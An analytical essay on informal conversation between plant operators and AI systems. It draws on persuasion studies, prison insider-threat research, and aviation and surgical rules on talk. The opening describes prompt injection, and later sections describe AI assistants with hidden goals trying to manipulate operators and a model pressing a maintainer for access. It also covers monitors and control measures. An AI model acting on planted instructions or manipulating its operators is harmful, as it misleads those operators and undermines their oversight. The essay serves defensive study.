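Even if an AI system has no tendency to manipulate anyone, an outsider can use it to manipulate its operators through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document, email or web page that the system reads. This works because a language model receives the operator's request and the retrieved material as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. It may follow the planted instructions or present the outsider's claims as its own advice.

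The weakness affects any assistant that reads outside material, not only the coding assistants that AISI mentions. An engineer who would be suspicious of a claim in a stranger's email doesn't have that warning sign when the same claim comes from the assistant that found the right procedure yesterday. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's good record can make its first wrong answer more persuasive, so an outsider who uses prompt injection can exploit the trust the system has earned.

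An outsider who gains control of the replies also doesn't need a leading developer's model to argue well. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small, freely available model with a second program that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the small model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o as of August 2024.

Banning small talk would leave the main route open, because the planted text arrives in documents and messages that the task requires. Informal use could still add to the danger. An operator who pastes in a news article, or asks a question that sends the system to the open web, brings in material that nobody at the plant has vetted. If the system has a lasting memory, planted text could also affect later shifts.

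Restricting the format of the system's messages would probably prevent more manipulation than restricting their topics. A system that can only fill in fixed fields could still report a false pressure reading, but it couldn't argue at length that operators should ignore the gauge.

### What informal talk adds

Levy and colleagues break the risk into three steps. The person and the system have to discuss the matter, the system has to try to persuade the person, and the attempt has to succeed. Multiplying the probability of each step, given the ones before it, gives the probability of all three.

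In a hypothetical example, an AI system discusses half of an operator's decisions with them, tries to mislead them in 1% of those discussions, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. It would corrupt 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.6 of all decisions, or three in 1,000. If informal conversation led the operator to discuss every decision with the system, the figure would double to six in 1,000. But where every approval request comes with an explanation from the system, it already discusses every decision, so informal conversation can't increase that share.

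Informal talk could still matter by creating more occasions for influence, revealing personal details and getting the operator used to granting favours. The evidence for each is different.

Having more chances to influence operators might matter most for their general attitudes. Levy and colleagues distinguish questions with definite answers, such as whether a piece of code has a fault, from questions of attitude, such as whether people exaggerate the risks of AI. They expect attitudes to take longer to change when people already hold firm views. Task communication is mostly about questions with definite answers. Months of open conversation would give a system many chances to suggest that a certain alarm is a nuisance or that double checks waste time. An operator who came to believe this might check less on every later decision.

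No experiment has tested this over months. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders, and they list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound an effect that otherwise fades. The concern is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests that people reveal personal details even in short conversations on other subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because such records "often contain personal data," although the participants were talking to strangers about policy or charity for 10 to 14 minutes. An operator on months of night shifts would presumably reveal more, and a system with memory could keep those details.

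The evidence that such details help a system persuade is weaker. Tailoring added less than half a point in the study of 76,977 people, and it didn't help in the flood-budget experiment with 407. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of their assistants a personality profile and the participant's answers about their knowledge of chatbots, programming and investing. The change in success rate ranged from a 19-point drop in the hiring scenario to a 20-point rise in the business one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also cite two earlier studies in which personal information did make AI more persuasive.

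All these experiments used fairly impersonal information. Knowing that an operator is exhausted, in debt or angry with management could help a system manipulate them far more than knowing their age or extraversion score. It would also help a human attacker. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research showing that language models can use information about people online to write effective phishing emails, and a stolen chat log could serve the same purpose. At present, the risk of theft is a better-supported reason to delete operators' personal remarks than the risk that the system itself will exploit them.

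One argument is that an operator who is friendly with a system may find it awkward to refuse small requests, such as skipping a confirmation step, and may then grant larger ones. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier work in which small talk and self-disclosure built rapport that could help with persuasion. The petition experiment also included commitment escalation, a strategy of working up from small agreements to larger ones. It raised signing by 20.6 points, near the top of a fairly narrow range. That happened within a single conversation, so it doesn't show that a habit forms.

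The most direct test of small talk found the opposite effect. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) showed people dialogues in which a company's AI representative either did or didn't make small talk. In one experiment, 388 participants each earned ten points they believed were worth money and could give any number of them to the AI. Those who had seen small talk gave 5.4 points on average, and the others gave 6.0. The difference is barely statistically significant, but in two other experiments small talk also lowered satisfaction, apparently because people found it unexpected and awkward.

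People responded better to small talk when it related to the purchase. A remark about coffee preferences seemed more natural from a shop selling coffee machines than one about the flu season. A control-room assistant that chatted about the plant might likewise avoid most of the awkwardness. People reading a shop's script for the first time also have no history with the AI, and the awkwardness may wear off over months. The claim that chatting creates a habit of granting favours therefore has no direct support, and the nearest evidence is slightly against it.

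### Could clumsy persuasion backfire?

A sceptic can argue that attempts at manipulation may make operators safer. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a specious argument may make an overseer more attentive or less trusting of the system. An operator who notices one odd appeal may check everything for the rest of the shift and may report the system.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. In the public policy experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that models told to manipulate used manipulative methods more than three times as often as the other models, but were no more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, but this is a correlation, and the models may have used these appeals when people were already resisting. Other methods, such as disparaging outsiders, were associated with more change in belief.

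Having to hide its intent also seems to make an AI system less persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a shopping chatbot promoted such products openly, compared with 41% when the chatbot was told to conceal its intent. A system that has to avoid an operator's suspicion might also lose some influence.

But people notice only the clumsy attempts, and an operator who catches several may become too confident of catching the rest. Knowing in general that a system may be persuading them doesn't seem to protect people much either. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose one, a fall of 5.7 points that could be due to chance.

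Specific warnings during the conversation worked much better. Wachowiak and colleagues had a second AI model monitor the exchange and privately alert the user when it detected signs of manipulation. This cut the hidden-goal assistant's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the monitor was a weaker model than the assistant. A monitor can warn operators about attempts they would have missed, whereas clumsy persuasion can alert them only when the system makes a mistake.

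The warnings also made people somewhat too cautious with honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, the monitor sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. The drop was smaller where people could offer a compromise. When an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder it needed, warned users usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the relevant text rather than refusing outright.

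## What does insider-threat research say about rapport?

An insider threat is harm done, knowingly or not, by someone with authorised access. Prisons have long dealt with a version of this, and they manage rapport between officers and prisoners instead of banning it. Many tell officers to talk with prisoners because it gives early warning of trouble, but they also train, supervise and rotate officers because talking exposes them to manipulation. Research on officers who broke the rules describes a gradual slide from small favours to serious breaches, but it can't show how much of the risk comes from friendly conversation.

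These lessons carry over to AI only in part. An employer can record everything an AI system writes to its operators, while no prison can record everything its prisoners say to staff. But the usual safeguards against insiders work best when staff face different influences, and they weaken when every operator talks to the same model.

### Why prisons want officers to talk

Prison officers spend their shifts among people who may want to manipulate them. The *Handbook on Dynamic Security and Prison Intelligence* (Bryans, 2015), a guide for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes three elements of prison security. Physical security consists of walls, locks and cameras, while procedural security consists of routines such as searches and headcounts. "Dynamic security" depends on alert staff who know the prisoners, talk with them and keep them usefully occupied.

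Days before an escape attempt, an officer who works on the wing might notice that a talkative prisoner has gone quiet, while a guard in a watchtower will probably see the attempt only once it has begun. Prisoners who find officers approachable may also come to them with a problem before it grows. Officers report what they see and hear, and the prison's intelligence staff piece the reports together.

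Building rapport can be an explicit part of a prison officer's job. Under an Australian Capital Territory policy that Bryans quotes, officers are to talk to prisoners, gain their trust and build rapport. Some prison systems organise whole prisons around this idea, dividing them into small living units, posting staff inside the units and giving each prisoner a case officer. Bryans cites comparative research in which such prisons had fewer assaults and other serious infractions without spending more on buildings or staff. These prisons differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from conversation.

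Bryans also accepts that frequent contact increases the risk of manipulation. He recommends training staff to recognise "conditioning", in which prisoners gradually get an officer used to bending the rules. His other precautions include moving staff between posts, searching them on arrival and paying them enough to make bribes less tempting. He also recommends that strict and lenient officers meet regularly, because prisoners can exploit disagreements between them.

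The benefits of dynamic security may not carry over well to AI. Officers learn much of what they know from prisoners whose interests differ from one another's. A prisoner who is afraid of a fight, for example, may tell an officer which prisoners are planning it. An operator who chats with a single AI system has no such informant, so any warning would have to come from the system itself. The officer also sees prisoners' faces, habits and friendships, while the operator may see only text the system has written. A technician inspecting the equipment, or a second model monitoring the first, would be a closer equivalent to the prison informant.

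Bryans also favours contact because prisons have a duty to treat prisoners humanely and prepare them for release. That is a good reason to talk to prisoners, but it doesn't apply to a troubleshooting assistant.

### How officers drift into improper relationships

Researchers use the term "boundary violation" for behaviour that erodes the professional distance between staff and prisoners. It covers anything from overlooking minor rule-breaking to smuggling and sexual relationships.

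The drift is usually gradual. An officer might start by using a nickname or relaxing a rule for one prisoner, then give that prisoner special attention, and eventually smuggle in contraband. *Memoirs of a Guard-Researcher*, which draws on its author's seven years inside, describes how prisoners identify receptive employees, subtly test them and then persist. Personnel files on 508 security staff whom Texas prisons disciplined between 1995 and 1998 show a similar process unfolding over weeks and months. Most of the violations occurred in the employee's first three years on the job.

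Part of the explanation is reciprocity. Officers can't enforce every rule all the time, and a prisoner whose small infractions they overlook may help to keep the wing quiet. This exchange can develop without affection. A similar one could develop between an operator and an AI agent that finishes its work faster when it has broader permissions. The operator grants an exception and gets an easier shift, and this can happen even if the two communicate only about the task.

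Small violations also give prisoners leverage. Once an officer has broken a rule, even by sharing food, the prisoner can threaten to report it. *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* warns that an inmate might also use an employee's personal disclosures to threaten the employee's family.

A ban on small talk with an AI system could create this kind of problem. An operator who has joked with the system against the rules may not report a strange request from it, because reporting it means handing over a log that includes the jokes. If many operators break the ban, it could therefore lead to fewer reports than a looser rule that they would follow.

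### How common the violations are

Dial and Worley (2008), in *Crossing the Line*, analysed what 367 male inmates in a southern US prison system reported about their own relationships with female staff. Friendship with a female officer was the most common violation, at 85%, and making a reverse-charge phone call to one was the least common, at 3%. Mild violations therefore seem far more common than some that extend outside the prison. The figures don't show how many friendships led to anything worse, and some inmates may have exaggerated or counted ordinary courtesy as friendship.

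Official figures are much lower, because they cover only the cases that someone noticed and investigated. According to The Independent's *Huge increase in prison officers investigated for relationships with inmates*, the number of officers investigated in England and Wales rose from 51 in 2020 to 144 in 2024. Ministry of Justice replies to freedom-of-information requests show a much smaller rise, from 43 in 2019/20 to 49 in 2023/24. The two counts may use different definitions. England and Wales have more than 20,000 prison officers, so even the higher figure is less than 1% of them in a year, and some of those investigated will have done nothing wrong.

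This research doesn't show how often friendly talk leads to improper relationships, which limits its use to anyone writing rules on conversation. *Prison Guard Predators* (Worley, Marquart and Mullings, 2003) drew on interviews with 32 inmates whom prisons had investigated for relationships with staff. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) also used interviews with 32 inmates, to study how prisons could prevent such relationships. These interviews can show how a relationship developed, but nearly all officers talk with prisoners, including officers who are never compromised. To measure the effect of conversation, researchers would have to compare units where officers talk more with units where they talk less, and count the incidents that conversation prevented as well as the officers it compromised.

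Working conditions seem to matter too. In a study of Texas officers, Worley and Worley linked boundary violations to poor pay, a lack of family support and the perception that other officers were also committing them. They argue that officers in these conditions take less pride in their work and so are more likely to become close to inmates. Experts cited by The Independent blame the increase in England and Wales on a recruitment and retention crisis that has left prisons with inexperienced staff.

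If the same is true of operators, an employer might reduce the risk more by improving the job than by restricting informal conversation. Someone who works nights alone and feels badly treated has more reason to confide in the system than someone with a colleague in the room. No study seems to have tested this with AI.

The Texas cases also differ from complacency in their timing. Complacency tends to grow as people get used to a reliable system, while the Texas violations were concentrated among newer employees. High turnover could explain part of that, since a prison with many new officers will have many cases among them. But a plant would be unwise to assume that only its veterans need watching.

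### Insiders who are deceived

Many officers in these cases must have known that they were breaking a rule, but an operator misled by an AI system may not know that anything is wrong. In *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues collected and analysed cases of people who were deceived in this way by other people. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their related paper, *Unintentional Insider Threat*, starts from the observation that people often harm organisations without malice.

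Carnegie Mellon's definition of an unintentional insider threat covers any action or inaction, without malicious intent, that causes harm or substantially raises the probability of serious harm later. An operator could qualify by approving a command without reading it, or by giving an agent far more access than it needs, even if the agent never misuses that access. Most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment would probably have met the definition if the dangerous command had been real.

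Such mistakes arise under different conditions from corruption. Research on human error generally points to heavy workload, time pressure, fatigue and confusing procedures. A plant with loyal, well-paid staff can have all of these at once.

Punishment is also less useful here. It may deter people who know they are breaking a rule, but someone who has been fooled doesn't know. Once they realise what happened, fear of punishment gives them a reason to delay reporting it, and during an attack that delay could be the most harmful part of the mistake. Bryans recommends that prisons offer confidentiality and senior managers' support to staff who report a colleague's misconduct. The same protection would make sense for operators who report that a system has misled them.

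In Carnegie Mellon's category for phishing and other social engineering, an outsider deceives an employee to get in and then uses software such as malware. An AI agent can make the malware unnecessary. If the outsider controls what the agent tells the operator, the operator may approve a harmful action that an authorised program then carries out with valid permissions. Security tools that look for foreign software could easily miss that action.

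### Safeguards when everyone talks to the same model

High-security organisations use several standard safeguards against insiders. The table gives a simplified version of four of them.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two authorised people take part in a sensitive action, and each can recognise a wrong step | The same influence is unlikely to corrupt or deceive both |
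| Rotation of posts | Staff move before they have spent too long with the same people | Influence depends on a particular relationship and weakens when it ends |
| Reliability screening | The employer checks people's records, conduct and circumstances, before hiring and often afterwards | These checks can identify most of the people who would be a risk |
| Contact reporting | Staff report suspicious approaches and improper relationships | Staff notice them and are willing to report them |

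The value of the two-person rule, best known from the handling of nuclear weapons, depends on the two people making different mistakes. Suppose each operator would accept one in five misleading requests from an AI system. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same misleading request only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

If the same model has given both operators the same persuasive explanation, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If each operator accepts a share *p* of misleading requests, and their decisions have a correlation *r*, both will accept a share *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, that is 12%, three times the share if their decisions were independent. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, the same as with a single operator.

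The same problem affects the layers of security that Bryans recommends. He wants at least three layers, and preferably five or more, between a prisoner and the outside world, so that an escape requires several failures. He also advises that a high-security unit repeat the main prison's checks instead of relying on them. For AI, this would mean that the second operator assesses the instrument readings before seeing the model's advice, or doesn't talk to the model at all, because two operators who read the same explanation are more like one layer than two.

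Rotation would be less effective at limiting rapport than it is in prisons, because an operator who moves to another control room may find the same model there, with the same manner and perhaps the same memory of earlier conversations. The move would also separate the operator from colleagues who might have noticed a change in behaviour. Wiping the system's memory would remove its information about the operator but would not reduce the operator's trust in it.

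Switching between models from different developers would be closer to real rotation, but operators would have to learn each model's weaknesses, and models trained on similar material may still share some of them. Regular shifts without the assistant are another option and would also help operators keep their manual skills.

Screening has a different problem with AI, which is that copies of one model can all be unreliable at once. If each new employee still has a 2% chance of being unreliable after screening, a plant that fills 50 posts with different people will have one unreliable employee on average, and the other 49 may notice. If copies of one model fill all 50 posts and the model has the same 2% chance of being unreliable, there is a 98% chance that no post is affected and a 2% chance that all of them are. The average is still one, but in the bad case no reliable copy is left to catch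 the others. Real copies would differ somewhat, because they receive different instructions and documents.

Contact reporting works best when the contacts that matter are rare. Operators who talk to a system all day can't usefully report each conversation, and the logs already record what was said. It would be more practical for them to report only the system's requests for secrecy or for exceptions to rules, and cases where it keeps pressing after a refusal. Bryans notes that colleagues may intimidate or ostracise someone who reports a coworker, so reporting a machine should be easier. But operators might still worry about looking foolish or losing a useful tool, and they can't report manipulation they haven't noticed.

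Covert testing seems to transfer best to AI. Managers in some prisons stage realistic breaches without warning, for example by asking an employee to try to smuggle in a forbidden item, to see whether anyone detects them. A plant could have its AI assistant make an improper but harmless request, then record which operators refuse it and which report it. The test works even if every operator uses the same model, because it measures the operators' behaviour directly.

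### Nadella's proposal

In an October post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Nobody can yet reliably trace a large model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as engineers can with traditional software. He concludes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it."

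Nadella wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, where it can't change them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, presented the proposal as seven rules for companies. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and no model should check its own work or control the evidence about its own behaviour. Companies should also keep testing the whole system, avoid depending on one model for an important outcome, and promptly disclose failures to those affected.

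Nadella also thinks companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. An authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task. He thinks developers must make models' written reasoning visible, but considers it too unreliable to rely on alone. He warns that using models to watch other models can produce "nested black boxes."

Much of this would limit the damage from a successful manipulation. If an operator can't give a system wider access, persuading that operator to do so achieves nothing. Microsoft hosts models from several developers, so it would benefit commercially if companies followed his advice to use more than one, but the engineering case doesn't depend on that.

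Nadella doesn't discuss how staff should talk to the models, which leaves open whether the person in charge of the emergency brake should talk to them at all. The brake works only if that person decides to use it, and a system that can talk to them can argue for more time. It would be safest to give the brake to someone who can see the plant's instruments and the system's record of actions but doesn't take advice from the system. Ordinary operators could also have a brake, since an extra person who can stop the system adds little risk where stopping it is safe.

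His comparison also suggests a different rule on conversation than prisons do. Employees are insiders too, and few employers stop them from chatting with each other. Employers mostly limit what each person can do alone. On this view, small talk with an AI system may be acceptable as long as no conversation can enable a dangerous action.

### Where AI differs from a human insider

Much of reliability screening examines a human insider's private life, for example for debts or a drinking problem. An AI system has no private life, and nobody can bribe it with money or threaten its family, so investigators would have to look instead at who trained it, who can change its instructions and which documents it reads. They would also find it harder to predict what it might ask for. A prison officer can guess that a prisoner may ask for a phone or drugs, but an AI system might ask for anything that would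 help it finish its task. Finishing its task was apparently the aim of the model that tried to win over a software maintainer in July 2026.

Only the operator has a private life to disclose. Between people, confiding usually invites a confidence in return, which gives each person some hold over the other. A system that responds to an operator's troubles with a story of its own risks nothing by telling it.

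The clearest advantage employers have over prison governors is that they can record the conversations. Prisons often have to reconstruct an improper relationship from later interviews, whereas a complete chat log would show when the first exception was granted and what came before it. Reading the logs is feasible at a modest scale. If 50 operators each exchange 60 messages with the system per shift and work 220 shifts a year, they produce 660,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

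The person reading the log could become habituated too, and gradual drift is hard to see in single messages. It might be better to read fewer conversations but follow the same operator over several months. Operators who know that someone reads the log may also move their more personal conversations to a chatbot on their own phone. That would keep the critical system out of those conversations, but any plant details they mentioned would leave the site.

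Copying creates dangers for screening, but it also helps engineers investigate a suspicious conversation. They can give another copy of the model the same messages and see what it does, then change one message at a time to find out what prompted the request. Nobody can rerun a prisoner's conversation with an officer. If the engineers find a fault, they can correct it at every post at once. To make replays possible, the plant has to keep the same version of the model and the same documents. Engineers may also need many attempts, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

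The system may have no hostile aim. Neither do many prisoners, but prisons take precautions anyway because officers can't reliably tell who is dangerous. A prison that keeps its officers away from prisoners misses warnings and treats people worse, whereas a plant that discourages small talk with a harmless system probably loses little beyond some goodwill among its staff, because operators can stay alert in other ways. The plant would lose much more if it also discouraged open questions about the equipment.

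## What do existing rules say about talk in high-hazard work?

High-hazard industries rarely ban small talk outright. US airlines must keep it out of the busiest parts of a flight. Pilots, controllers and nuclear operators also use fixed wording or steps for messages that would be dangerous to misunderstand. Otherwise, staff can mostly talk as they like.

Rules and guidance on AI are less specific about talk. The main ones warn about overreliance, and some also warn about attachment or manipulation, but none of them settles whether an operator may chat informally with the system.

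### Flight 212 and the sterile flight deck rule

Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 crashed on the morning of 11 September 1974 while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, through patchy ground fog with 82 people on board. The first officer was flying, while the captain handled the radio and the checklists. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the approach from the plane's recorders. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Charlotte, North Carolina* (1975), the pilots chatted on and off about subjects unrelated to the flight until less than three minutes before the crash.

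About a minute after that chat ended, the crew spent 35 seconds discussing whether a tower in view belonged to a local amusement park. During those seconds the plane sank below 1,800 feet, the lowest altitude allowed before the next navigation point. An alarm sounded when the plane was 1,000 feet above the ground, and the crew silenced it. The captain then missed three required callouts. The plane hit the ground 3.3 miles short of the runway, and 72 people died, one of them 29 days later.

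The crash is not as clear a case against small talk as its reputation suggests. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's lack of altitude awareness, which it blamed on their failure to follow procedures. It considered the earlier chat both distracting and a symptom of a lax atmosphere that lasted throughout the approach. But it couldn't establish exactly why both pilots lost track of their altitude.

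It raised the possibility, which it called speculative, that the pilots had mixed up two ways of measuring height. The captain had mentioned 1,800 feet, measured from sea level, but the pilots' main altimeters showed height above the airport. Both men may have believed they were 1,000 feet higher than they were. The alarm might have corrected them, but the investigators heard testimony suggesting that many pilots regarded it as a nuisance, which sounds like habituation.

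The conversation about the tower is also borderline. The pilots were partly trying to work out where they were, which is a legitimate task, although one of them added that the park was "supposed to be real nice." A rule against off-topic talk would clearly have covered the earlier chat but might not have stopped this exchange.

The US Federal Aviation Administration cited the crash when it proposed limits on cockpit talk in 1980. Its final rule, *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981), is usually called the sterile flight deck or sterile cockpit rule. During "critical phases of flight," airline pilots may not do anything that could distract them from flying, and airlines may not ask them to. These phases include taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet, except cruise. The banned activities include eating meals, pointing out sights to passengers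 and "nonessential conversations."

The FAA explained that crews are busiest in these phases, so a distraction could make them forget something essential, such as lowering the landing gear. It defined extraneous conversation as talk unrelated to the safe operation of the aircraft, "such as discussions concerning politics or the passing scenery."

The FAA had first proposed a stricter rule covering everything except cruise. Some commenters objected that short flights have hardly any cruise. Another argued that conversation can keep a crew alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in this argument, which was part of why it allowed free talk above 10,000 feet. It concluded that the remaining ban was too short to make crews less safe.

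Another commenter worried that silence could hide a pilot's incapacitation. The FAA replied that incapacitation has other symptoms, which crews learn to recognise. The commenter's concern resembles the argument that operators should chat with an AI system to notice odd behaviour.

Some airlines wanted to set their own policies instead. The FAA refused, because its earlier efforts to encourage voluntary limits had not fully worked and it couldn't enforce a company's policy.

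In 2014 the regulator added a stricter limit on personal devices. The eCFR's current *Flight crewmember duties* bars pilots from using their own phones or laptops at their stations at any point in a flight, except for operating the aircraft, emergencies and approved work communication. It therefore prohibits a pilot at 35,000 feet from chatting idly with an AI app on a personal phone, but does not prohibit idle chat with the other pilot.

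### Do pilots comply, and does it help?

Before issuing the rule, the FAA reviewed 475 reports of errors apparently caused by distraction, which came from a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Twelve years later, in *The Sterile Cockpit*, Sumwalt (1993) reviewed 63 reports from the same system that involved breaches of the rule. The plane had strayed from its assigned altitude in 48% of them and off course in another 14%. A further 14% involved mistakes on runways.

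Conversation between crew members was the most common breach. Sumwalt thought most breaches were unintentional, and habit may explain some of them. One commuter pilot, whose flights often cruised at 8,000 feet, blamed an altitude error on being used to talking at that height. The pilot suggested that crews on such flights start the silent period at a set distance from the airport.

Rank can make the rule hard to enforce. ASRS Directline, the bulletin that published Sumwalt's article, quotes a report in which two junior crew members were unwilling to ask the captain to "please shut up so we could fly the airplane."

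Crews have continued to break the rule on flights that ended in fatal crashes, including Comair Flight 5191 in 2006 and Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009. None of this shows how often crews obey the rule or how many accidents it has prevented. Pilots file reports mostly when something has gone wrong, so chatting during a safe descent usually goes unreported. Flying has become much safer since 1981, but aircraft, alarms and training have also improved, so the gain can't be credited to the rule alone.

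The rule can also discourage crew from reporting important problems. In July 1995, a passenger door came off a turboprop at 600 feet, shortly after take-off. The flight attendant beside it had heard the door leaking but hadn't thought of calling the pilots, because the sterile period was in force. She later said she would have called about a fire or a problem passenger. The rule would have permitted her call, but she thought it was stricter than it was.

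Some airlines have responded by giving cabin crew lists of what to report, such as smoke or unusual noises. Japan Airlines also told attendants to call even if they weren't sure. An employer that limits talk with an AI system could face the same problem if operators think a ban on chat also covers vague questions.

### Copies of the rule in hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed the idea, and researchers can observe an operation more easily than a flight deck. They first found that it was hard to decide when the critical phase is. Both pilots are busy at the same time during a landing, but in heart surgery the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, have their hardest moments at different times.

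Wadhera, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Is the "sterile cockpit" concept applicable to cardiovascular surgery*, measured these differences and decided against a silent period. They identified eight critical events in the use of the heart-lung machine and introduced a structured, unambiguous way to communicate about each. Communication breakdowns fell from 11.5 to 7.3 per operation. Staff averaged 35 exchanges per operation before the change and 47 after it, although chance could explain that increase. The rate of breakdowns fell from about one in every three exchanges to one in six.

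The study compared 18 earlier operations with 16 later ones and had no separate control group, so other changes may have contributed. But it suggests that a team can reduce misunderstandings by improving the important messages, without restricting the rest.

Letting staff judge when to chat works only partly. In *More Than Talking About the Weekend*, Widmer, Keller and colleagues (2018) recorded talk unrelated to the patient in 125 abdominal operations. It made up about 13% of the surgical team's communication, and most of it concerned other work, such as the next patient. Small talk occurred a median of 0.7 times per hour in operations that surgeons rated as difficult, compared with 1.2 in easier ones. They concluded that hospitals should support this self-regulation rather than try to suppress such talk entirely.

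A newer study found a gap in that self-regulation. Wietzorrek, Craenen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery*, recorded 24 heart operations and estimated staff members' workload from their heartbeats. People chatted more when their own workload was low. But when a person's workload was high, colleagues around them tended to chat more. The talk may have added to the strain, or colleagues with little to do may not have noticed that someone was struggling. Heartbeats also reflect physical effort and emotion, so they are a rough measure of workload.

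An AI system may not notice when an operator is busy unless its designers give it that information. A chat window is easier to ignore than a person talking in the room, but a spoken assistant probably is not.

The timing of talk matters too, and talk may be risky even when the work doesn't feel difficult. In Widmer and colleagues' operations, small talk was most frequent at the end, after the senior surgeon had left and the remaining staff were closing the wound. *Impact of case-relevant and case-irrelevant communication within the surgical team* (Tschan, 2015) linked more off-topic talk in this closing phase to higher odds of infection at the incision (odds ratio 1.29, margin of error 1.08 to 1.55). More talk about the case was linked to fewer deep infections. The study covered 167 patients, according to *Operation security*, a summary by the Bern hospital Inselspital.

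This is one of the few findings that link small talk to physical harm, but it is a correlation. Tired teams may both chat more and close wounds less carefully. If the talk does contribute to harm, staff are relaxing while lapses still matter, and operators could do the same after the hard part of a reactor start-up.

Other interruptions also often peak at bad moments. *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks* cites a study of 30 procedures in which there were 9 distracting events per hour while patients were under stable anaesthesia, 17 while they were being put to sleep and 30 while they were waking up. *A Quantitative Analysis of Intraoperative Distractions and When They Occur* found that surgical staff faced the most disruption while cutting out or joining sections of bowel, when they have many critical decisions to make. Not all of these distractions were conversation,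 so a rule on small talk would remove only some of them.

The closest copy of the aviation rule comes from ward rounds, in which doctors visit each patient in turn. In *A Simple Solution for a Complex Problem*, Treloar, Herath and colleagues (2025) filmed 71 ordinary bedside visits at an Australian hospital, then 70 under "sterile cockpit" rules. The rules banned interruptions and side conversations, gave each person a role, and required the note-taker to read the plan back to the team.

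The share of major points that reached the patient's notes accurately rose from 64% to 78%. Side conversations fell from 1.5 per visit to 0.4. Both groups had 15 major points written down wrongly, so the gain came from fewer omissions. Doctors also asked patients more questions, which suggests that less side talk can leave more room for useful talk.

It's unclear how much of this came from the ban on side conversations. The note-taker read the plan back in 91% of the new visits and 1% of the old ones, and Treloar and colleagues give the read-back much of the credit. Different doctors also led the two sets of visits (men led 39% of the new ones and 92% of the old ones), so the doctors who led the new visits may have been more thorough.

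### Does small talk help crews work together?

Many people who defend limits on talk also think crews need some of it. Sumwalt writes that crews are most effective when they talk, even if it's only to get to know each other. Widmer and colleagues suggest that small talk can relieve tension and improve the atmosphere in a surgical team.

There is little evidence for this. Widmer and colleagues counted conversations but didn't measure whether teams that chatted more worked better together, and Sumwalt cites no study. The benefit with the best evidence is still alertness on long, quiet stretches, which the FAA accepted and the driving experiments support.

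People who know each other may also find it easier to speak up. The two crew members who couldn't ask their captain to be quiet might have been able to ask a captain they knew well. This is a weak reason to chat with an AI system, which doesn't need encouragement to object as a junior colleague might. The operator's willingness to challenge the system matters more, and no one has shown that friendliness increases it.

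### Standard phrases

The sterile flight deck rule restricts what crews talk about and when, and radio phraseology also restricts the words they use. Air traffic controllers and pilots in most countries use standard phrases based on those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. These phrases keep messages short and discourage slang and chat. The main error they prevent is two people taking the same words to mean different things.

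The worst example is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A KLM co-pilot radioed that the plane was "now at take-off." The controller thought the plane was waiting in position, but it was already accelerating towards the other 747 on the runway. Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only when giving, repeating or cancelling a clearance to take off, and say "departure" otherwise.

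Standard phrases can't cover everything. A flight crew that notices a strange smell can declare an emergency with a set word, but has to describe the smell in its own words. International rules therefore allow plain language when no standard phrase fits, and pilots and controllers on international flights have to show they speak English well enough to handle unexpected situations.

Fixed phrases can also make other wording seem less serious. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they were running out of fuel and asked for "priority," but never declared an emergency. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 people. Controllers used to hearing a particular word for an emergency may react less strongly to a plain description of one.

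### Read-back and three-way communication

Standard phrases don't help if the listener mishears them. Pilots therefore repeat important instructions, such as an altitude or a clearance to land, and the controller listens for mistakes. This is called read-back.

Nuclear plants use a similar method called three-way communication. When a supervisor tells a technician to close valve 2A, the technician repeats the instruction and the supervisor confirms it. If the technician heard "3A," the supervisor has a chance to catch the error before anyone touches a valve.

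Medical teams call this closed-loop communication. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* recommends addressing the person by name, making eye contact where possible, and having the recipient confirm that they understood the message and completed the task. It compares this to a messaging app, where a "seen" mark doesn't show that the recipient understood the message. This is the same idea as Clark and Brennan's grounding.

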